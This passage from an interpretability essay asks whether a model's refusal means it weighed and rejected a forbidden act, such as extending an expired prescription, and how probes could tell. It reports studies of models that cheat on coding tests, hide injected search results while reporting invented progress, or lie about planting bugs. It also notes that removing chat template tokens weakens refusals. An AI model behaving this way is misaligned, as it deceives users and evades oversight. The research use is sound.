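A more controlled experiment gave a similar result. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and lower food costs, then wrote the start of its answer so that it picked the option it preferred less. "BUT" appeared strongly in the readout right after this choice. It was much weaker when they made the model pick its preferred option or state a wrong fact. Despite this sign of objection, the model went on to argue for the less preferred option in 88% of cases.

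A model's activations can also represent something that its reply leaves out. In an audit of Opus 4.5, a testing program returned invented search results claiming that Anthropic had shut down its interpretability team. The readout within those results contained "fake", "injection" and "fraud". The model's reply ignored the results and reported made-up research progress instead. When the user asked whether it had seen them, "honest" and "disclosure" appeared in the readout. The researchers say the model left out the results because it took them for an attempt at manipulation, but they didn't test this by removing the representation.

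When nothing in the prompt suggests misconduct, words about misconduct in the readout are less likely to come from the model's understanding of the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tasks. They gave it 40 ordinary coding requests, half of which included no test to cheat on. When they started its response with "I", words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" appeared in the readout. These words were almost absent from the readout of a comparison model without this training.

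So a model can represent misconduct even in situations that give it no occasion to misbehave. But the words were already common in an earlier version of the model, which had only been trained on documents describing how to cheat and had not yet practiced cheating. Further training on coding tasks made them more frequent. At the earlier stage, they may reflect what the model had learned about cheating rather than a tendency to cheat.

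### Recognizing harm and refusing

When a user asks for something harmful, the model has to represent the forbidden act to understand the request. It might then recognize the harm and refuse, and these could be separate steps. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) tested whether they are separate in open chat models, including Llama 3 and Qwen2.

The study found that activations at the end of the user's instruction clustered by whether the request was harmful. Activations at the special tokens that the chat template adds between the instruction and the model's reply clustered by whether the model would refuse. The two groupings did not always match closely, so a model may represent a request as harmful and still comply, or refuse a request that it represents as harmless.

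Steering along the harmfulness direction could also make a model refuse. That result alone could mean that the model has a single representation for both harm and refusal. The researchers therefore designed a task in which changing the model's judgment of harm would lead to a different reply than changing its tendency to refuse. Steering along the harmfulness direction and steering along the refusal direction had opposite effects on this task, which is good evidence that the two directions are distinct.

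Leaving out the template tokens after the instruction lowered the share of harmful requests that the models refused:

| Model | With the template tokens | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 100% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | 96% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2 Instruct 7B | 98% | 81.3% |

This suggests that part of the refusal depends on those positions. But these models learned to refuse with the template in place, so removing part of it could also weaken the effects of their training in general.

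These experiments come closer to showing that a model rejected an option than a word in a readout does, because they distinguish an assessment of harm from a refusal and suggest that the assessment can cause the refusal. However, the user proposed the act in these experiments. In the pharmacy example, the customer asked only for a refill, so a model could recognize the expired prescription as a reason to refuse without ever thinking of changing the date.

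An experiment on honesty is closer to the pharmacy case because nobody asked the model to lie. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 records of 27 tasks in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and secretly planted one. They asked it for a short progress report, in which it could admit the fabrication or present the bug as real. Another model scored the reports from 0 (an open admission) to 1 (an explicit lie), and the average was 0.25.

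The researchers then trained the model to reflect on its principles. They interrupted unfinished tasks with questions such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" and trained it only on the written answers. After this training, the average dishonesty score fell to 0.07, even though the test included no interruption or request to reflect. Words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" also appeared more often in the readout before the model wrote its report. Ablating the directions for 176 related words raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's score at 0.25.

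Representations of ethical concepts therefore helped keep the trained model honest. This supports the idea that something like an evaluation can affect what a model does without appearing in its text. It doesn't show that the model represented a dishonest report and rejected it, since concepts like "honestly" could promote an honest report directly.

The same training also worked on a second test, in which the model received hidden instructions to deceive users. The average deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05. Ablating 63 ethical words raised it only to 0.23, so some of the improvement must have come from elsewhere in the model or from concepts that weren't on the list.

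Gurnee and colleagues also warn that well-practiced behavior can bypass the representations that the lens reads, as when a model kept writing Spanish after they swapped "Spanish" for "French". They raise this as a way for misconduct to escape detection, but it could also apply to good conduct. A pharmacy model trained on thousands of similar refusals might decline the refill automatically, in which case the readout might show neither the forged date nor any objection to it.

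## How could one tell a rejected option from one never represented?

If the pharmacy model's readout contains neither the altered date nor any objection to it, the model may never have represented the edit, or the lens may have missed it. Even if words about altering the date appear, they may come only from the model's instructions. Researchers therefore need to know what would count as evidence of a rejection and how much they can conclude from finding nothing.

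### What a rejection would have to show

Evidence that the model rejected an option would have to include four things:

- The signal tracks the specific option. A signal for altering the expiry date should respond to changes in what that edit would do, and not to changes in some other edit.
- The signal belongs to the model's own choice of action and not just to the topic, so it should be stronger when the model could make the edit itself.
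- The signal comes with an evaluation of the edit, which changes when the reasons change. If the doctor has renewed the prescription and asked the pharmacy to update the record, the same edit is proper.
- The evaluation affects the outcome, so that removing it makes the edit more likely.

Two of Sion's four contrasts for studying unchosen options overlap with this list. One swaps an unchosen continuation while holding the choice fixed, to test whether the signal is specific to that continuation. Another alters the representation of a candidate future and measures the effect on the choice. The remaining two rule out simpler explanations, such as reading the answer off the prompt, and look for signs of a computation in progress. Sion studies how models represent possible futures, so the contrasts don't test whether the model evaluated an option before rejecting it.

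The causal test can mislead if researchers use it alone. Suppose training has given the model an aversion to tampering that keeps it from representing such an edit. If researchers removed the aversion, the model would represent the edit for the first time and start making it, just as it would if it had been rejecting the edit all along. Researchers would therefore also need to find a signal of the edit in the activations from the unaltered run.

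### What do recordings from animals show?

Neuroscientists have found several of these kinds of evidence in animals, though not all in one experiment. The rat recordings that Sion draws on come from Johnson and Redish (2007), *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*. In those recordings, the position decoded from neural activity swept ahead of the animal at a junction.

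Johnson (2008), in *On the use of cognitive maps*, a doctoral dissertation, describes these experiments in detail. The data came from three rats and four recording sessions, each with 33 to 72 cells. One maze had four T-junctions in a row. The other had a single junction, and a tone told the rat which side had food. Cells in the hippocampus tend to fire when the rat is in a particular part of the maze, so Johnson could estimate the represented position x from the firing s with Bayes' rule:

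$$p(x \mid s) = \frac{p(s \mid x)\,p(x)}{p(s)}$$

The term p(s | x) is the probability of that firing when the rat is at x. Johnson learned it from the rat's movements around the maze. At the choice point, sweeps occurred about 0.63 times a second and lasted about 0.15 seconds each. They ran mostly ahead of the rat and followed one arm at a time. Sweeps also occurred when a rat had taken the wrong turn and did not hear the sound it expected. The decoded position then ran on towards the feeder or back towards the other arm, so the sweeps seem tied to the choice the rat currently faced.

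In one session, the decoder detected only 0.21 sweeps per lap, so at least 79% of laps had no detected sweep, yet the rat performed at 93%. It may usually have chosen without representing the other arm. But this session also had the fewest recorded cells, so the decoder may have missed some sweeps.

Later recordings suggest that a rat's brain can represent an unchosen path without any sign of deliberation. *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus* (Kay, Chung and colleagues, 2019, preprint) reports recordings from rats as they approached a fork, often at speed. Some cells for the left and right arms fired in turn, one arm per cycle of about 125 milliseconds. The decoded activity of whole groups of cells alternated between the arms for at least four cycles in a row in 141 periods, 93 of which were individually unlikely to be chance. The alternation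 was common while rats ran without the head movements that researchers associate with deliberation, and the decoded activity did not reliably predict which arm the rat would take. These recordings don't show that the rat compared the two arms.

Recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region involved in judging how valuable options are, provide evidence of evaluation. Rich and Wallis (2016), in *Decoding subjective decisions from orbitofrontal cortex*, recorded activity there while monkeys chose between two options. The activity alternated between patterns associated with the value of the option the monkey went on to choose and patterns associated with the value of the other option. Unlike the rat recordings, these recordings contain a signal about how good the unchosen option is.

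Decoding a value doesn't show that it influenced the decision. Ballesta and colleagues address this gap in a later *Nature* paper, whose title, as given in Neuroscience News' *New Insight Into How Brain Neurons Influence Choices*, states that values in this region "are causally related to economic choices". Together, the monkey studies are reasonable evidence that an animal can represent an unchosen option, value it and turn it down because of that value. But choosing the better of two rewards differs from refusing a profitable act because it is wrong, and none of these experiments included a forbidden option.

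### What the rival histories predict

Several internal histories could lead a language model to the same refusal, and each would produce a different pattern of results. The table covers the four histories from the pharmacy case and the learned aversion described above.

| What happened inside the model | Signal for the edit when the model could make it | Signal when the model is a bystander or the edit is blocked | Effect of removing the negative evaluation |
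|---|---|---|---|
| It never represented the edit | None | None | No more edits than before |
| It represented the edit only in understanding the prompt | Present | About as strong | No more edits than before |
| The edit was a candidate but lost to another reply | Present, then fades | Weaker | No more edits than before, though weakening the other reply produces some |
| It evaluated the edit and rejected it | Present, with a negative evaluation | Weaker | More edits |
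| A learned aversion kept the edit from coming up | None | None | The signal appears and edits follow |

A single test can't separate all five cases. Researchers have to change the model's role to tell whether an edit is a candidate or is represented only as part of the prompt. To tell whether a candidate was rejected or lost to another reply, they have to remove the evaluation.

These predictions assume that the methods work perfectly. If the model stores its evaluation along several directions and researchers remove only one, an edit the model rejected could look like one that merely lost to a stronger reply. Both causes can also contribute, since a mildly negative evaluation might matter only because another reply was already strong.

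### A proposed experiment

The following design is a proposal, and its numbers are invented. It uses a simulated pharmacy in which a customer asks for a refill of an expired prescription. Every prompt includes a rule against extending prescriptions and describes two AI systems. System A answers the customer and can edit records, while System B only writes a summary of the exchange. The prompt then ends with two sentences that vary:

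1. Either "The expiry date is editable and the phone number is locked" or "The phone number is editable and the expiry date is locked".
2. Either "You are System A" or "You are System B".

This gives four versions with almost the same words, so a signal that reflects only the topic should be about equally strong in all of them. As in Sion's late condition, the text before the varying sentences is identical, and so are its activations. Any difference must arise after the prompt begins to state what the model can do and who it is.

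Researchers would train a probe for the date edit and fix its layer and token position in advance. If S is the probe's average score, they would then calculate:

$$D = (S_{\text{agent, available}} - S_{\text{agent, blocked}}) - (S_{\text{bystander, available}} - S_{\text{bystander, blocked}})$$

Suppose the four scores, in the order of the formula, are 0.62, 0.30, 0.36 and 0.28. Making the edit available raises the score by 0.32 when the model is the agent and by 0.08 when it is a bystander, so D is 0.24. The subtraction removes whatever all four prompts share, as well as the effect of reading that the date is editable. The remaining difference depends on the model being able to make the edit itself.

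D could also be too small. A model in the role of System B might imagine what System A could do, which would raise the bystander score. A model that can't edit the date might still consider editing it before rejecting the idea as impossible. A D near zero would therefore be weaker evidence than a clearly positive one.

The researchers would look for an evaluation by adding matched prompts in which the edit is proper because the doctor has renewed the prescription. The average difference between activations for the forbidden and proper edits would give a candidate direction for "this edit is wrong", but that direction might only represent whether the doctor has renewed the prescription. Removing it could then lead the model to make more edits because it mistakenly treats the prescription as valid. The researchers could reduce this risk by using several unrelated reasons why the edit is proper,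 such as a typing error in the original date or a practice database with no real patients. A direction common to all of these cases is more likely to represent the judgment that the edit is wrong than to represent any one fact.

They would then remove that direction in the version where the edit is forbidden and the model could make it. If the model had been rejecting the edit, it should now make it more often. To help show that the effect is specific, they could also remove random directions of the same size, and separately the evaluation of a different forbidden act, such as waiving the fee for the drug. If removing the latter also led the model to alter the date, the original direction would probably carry general caution rather than a judgment about the edit.

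If the model passed every test, the best explanation would be that it had represented the edit as something it could do and held back because of an evaluation. But the evaluation might instead promote the familiar refusal directly, without acting on the edit, while the edit happened to be represented alongside it. To check this, the researchers could remove the evaluation and measure how the edit's signal changes. If the evaluation works by suppressing the edit, that signal should grow before the model writes anything.

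### What does a negative reading support?

Suppose the probe finds no sign of the edit. How much this tells us depends on the test's sensitivity, which is the share of cases with the representation that the test detects. It also depends on the false alarm rate, the share of cases without the representation in which the test reports one anyway. The third quantity is the prior, the probability we gave to the representation being present before running the test. With sensitivity s, false alarm rate f and prior π, Bayes' rule gives:

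$$P(\text{present} \mid \text{negative}) = \frac{(1-s)\,\pi}{(1-s)\,\pi + (1-f)(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose models represented the edit in 100 of 200 refusals, so the prior is 0.5, and the test has a false alarm rate of 5%. With a sensitivity of 0.40, the test misses the edit in 60 of the 100 refusals where it was represented and correctly finds nothing in 95 of the other 100. The edit was therefore present in 60 of the 155 cases with a negative reading, a probability of 0.39. That probability falls to 0.21 (25 of 120) at a sensitivity of 0.75 and to 0.05 (5 of 100) at 0.95.

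The answer also changes a great deal with the prior:

| Sensitivity | Prior of 0.1 | Prior of 0.5 | Prior of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.32 |

If the prompt explicitly forbids altering dates, the model almost certainly represents that edit in some form while reading, so a negative reading mostly suggests that the probe is poor. It is much harder to set a prior on whether the model represents the edit as a candidate action, because it can represent the rule without ever representing the edit as something it might do.

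Uncertainty about the sensitivity also weakens the conclusion. If sensitivities of 0.40 and 0.95 were equally likely, a negative reading would lower a prior of 0.5 to 0.25, which is much closer to the result for the middling test than for the good one.

Ten negative readings from tests with a sensitivity of 0.40 would lower the probability that the model represented the edit from 0.5 to about 0.01, but only if each test missed the representation for unrelated reasons. If all ten were linear probes and the model stored the edit in a form that linear probes can't detect, they would all miss it, and the probability would stay at 0.39 however many probes the researchers added.

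### Why is sensitivity hard to measure?

To measure a probe's sensitivity, researchers need cases where they know the representation is present. Chosen options provide such cases, because a model that makes an edit must have represented it in some way. If a probe detected the edit in all of 59 such cases, researchers could say with 95% confidence that its sensitivity was above 0.95, since a probe with a sensitivity of 0.95 or lower would have less than a 5% chance of detecting all 59. Researchers can't use the output to label rejected options, because it is the same whether or not the model considered the edit.

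Johnson faced a similar problem with rats. Researchers usually validate a position decoder by comparing its estimate with the rat's actual location, but this doesn't work when the decoder is supposed to find places where the rat is not. Johnson instead compared the firing with several models of how a represented position might move, including one for noise, to find which fitted best. This can show that the activity is organized, but it can't confirm that the decoded position is correct.

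Research on rats has an advantage because the animal can visit both arms of the maze. A decoder can learn how the cells fire in each arm, then look for the same pattern while the rat is still at the junction. The nearest equivalent for a language model is to train a probe on prompts where the model takes an option, then apply the probe to prompts where the model doesn't.

Such a probe may fail to detect rejected options, which are the cases that matter here. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first records whether the edit is represented, and the second records how close the model is to making it. The activation is (1, 3) when the model makes the edit and (0, 0) when the edit never comes up. A probe with the weights (1, 3) and a constant of −5 separates these cases, giving them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. If the model represents the edit but rejects it, the activation might be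 (1, 0). The probe then gives a probability of 0.02 and classifies the edit as absent, so it would miss every rejected edit despite detecting every chosen one.

A probe trained on chosen options could easily learn to detect that something is about to be written. This risk is more than theoretical, since in Han and colleagues' logic puzzles the activations revealed the answer the model was about to name far better than the one it would settle on. Both sensitivity controls that Sion's probe passed have the same limitation, because they concern the chosen branch.

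Another approach is to ask a model to think about something without mentioning it, as in the experiment where Claude was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence. The researchers then know what the unspoken thought should be about. But when the lens found no fruit, they had no independent way to tell whether it had missed the thought or the model had not followed the instruction. The experiment also tested for a thought about a topic, rather than about an action the model could take.

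### Where a search could miss the option

A sensitivity figure applies only to the layers and positions where researchers measured it. Sion's probe failed its first control at layer 56, with an accuracy of 0.399, but the same data gave 0.752 at layer 40. The Jacobian lens has a similar blind spot in the first third of the layers.

Searching everywhere makes false alarms likely. At 62 vectors per token, as in Sion's recordings, a 500-token prompt would produce 31,000 vectors. With a false alarm rate of 5% at each place, searching just 100 independent places gives a 99% chance of at least one false alarm. Researchers can prevent this with a stricter threshold, but they will then miss more weak signals, which may include those for rejected options. The option might also appear after the prompt, for instance when the model has written "I'm sorry, but" and is selecting an alternative to offer.

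Many actions, such as "extend the expiry date by a month", don't correspond to a single token, so the standard Jacobian lens has no direction for them. A model might also represent such an action only as a link between a verb at one token and an object at another, in which case no single activation would contain all of it.

Linear methods can also miss information that the model could use. Suppose the first number in an activation is 1 if the edit is to the date and −1 if it is to the phone number. The second number is 1 if the date is editable and −1 if the phone number is. The edit is available when the numbers match, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and blocked at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two groups, and both average (0, 0), so a steering vector computed as the difference between their averages would be zero. An MLP in a later layer could still easily separate them.

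This can happen in trained networks. Sion cites Li and colleagues (2023), who found a nonlinear representation of the board in a model trained on sequences of Othello moves. A nonlinear probe could find such a code, but its success would be weaker evidence, because the probe could also succeed by comparing the two numbers itself, even if the model never compared them.

The lens also misses most of the model's features, according to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. When the representations it does read were suppressed, the model could still write fluently and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. An empty readout is therefore stronger evidence that the model didn't reason deliberately about the edit than that it didn't represent the edit at all.

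### Training a model to hold a known option

Researchers can avoid part of the labeling problem by training a known representation into the model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a test on a model trained to exploit biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The lens returned "reward" and "bias", so it detected a disposition the researchers knew was there. But this model acted on its disposition, as did the one trained to cheat on programming tasks, so neither can show how well the lens finds an option that a model represents but doesn't use.

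A different kind of training could provide such cases. For example, a model could learn to update the expiry date when the prompt for an order ends in "approved" and to write to the doctor when it ends in "refused". The activations before the last word can't depend on that word, so they are identical in both versions.

The model might still retrieve the edit only after reading the last word, much as Qwen-3 seems to retrieve its rhyme late in the line. To rule this out, researchers could prevent the last word and everything after it from attending to the part of the prompt that describes the edit. If the model still made the correct edit after "approved", it must have stored the edit somewhere before that word. The "refused" version would then contain the same stored edit as an unchosen option in a known location. How often a probe found it would be a direct estimate of the probe's sensitivity.

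This is only a partial remedy. Training might produce a stronger and tidier representation than any that arises naturally, so the estimate would probably be too high. The stored edit would also be an instruction the model was waiting for permission to carry out, so it wouldn't have gone through the evaluation that separates a rejected plan from one that was never needed. Small networks offer a closer comparison, since the Sokoban agent abandons routes for reasons that researchers can trace to a particular wall. A method that failed to find those routes would be a poor choice for a language model, but finding them wouldn't show that the method is sensitive enough for a system that stores actions so differently.

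### Could anyone ever assert that the option was absent?

The best argument for sometimes asserting absence is that scientists routinely do it. A doctor can rule out a fracture with an X-ray that would almost certainly have shown one. Sion holds that a null result from a sensitive test with enough data must be allowed to count against a specific hypothesis. Without that rule, no experiment could contradict the claim that a model had secretly considered a crime. Interpretability researchers can also search more thoroughly than neuroscientists, because they can record every activation, repeat a run exactly, and change one number at a time.

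One objection to this distinction is that whether an option counts as absent depends on the decoder used to look for it. A model's activations depend entirely on its weights and the text it has processed. If the prompt says that the date is editable, a powerful enough decoder could recover this from the activations and work out that the model could change the date, while a weak enough decoder would recover nothing. It isn't obvious which decoder is the right one. Linear probes are convenient, but the model's own later layers are not linear. A better standard would be whether the edit is present in a form that the rest of the model could use as a candidate action, but researchers have no complete list of such forms.

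Causal tests don't fully solve this problem. Researchers could compare the probability of every reply when the edit is available and when it is blocked. If no probability changed, they could conclude that the edit's availability had no effect on the output. But the model might still have considered the edit and firmly rejected it.

These objections seem decisive against an unqualified claim that the model never represented the edit, but they are much weaker against a claim with a stated scope. After the right calibration, researchers could report that they had run a probe on 300 refusals, at the last token of the prompt and in a given range of layers. They could add that the probe detects stored but unused edits 95% of the time, and that it flagged the edit no more often in these refusals than on prompts where the edit was blocked. That would be good evidence against the kind of representation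 the probe was calibrated to find. It would not cover an edit that the model represented only while writing its reply, or one that it might consider if the customer were more desperate.
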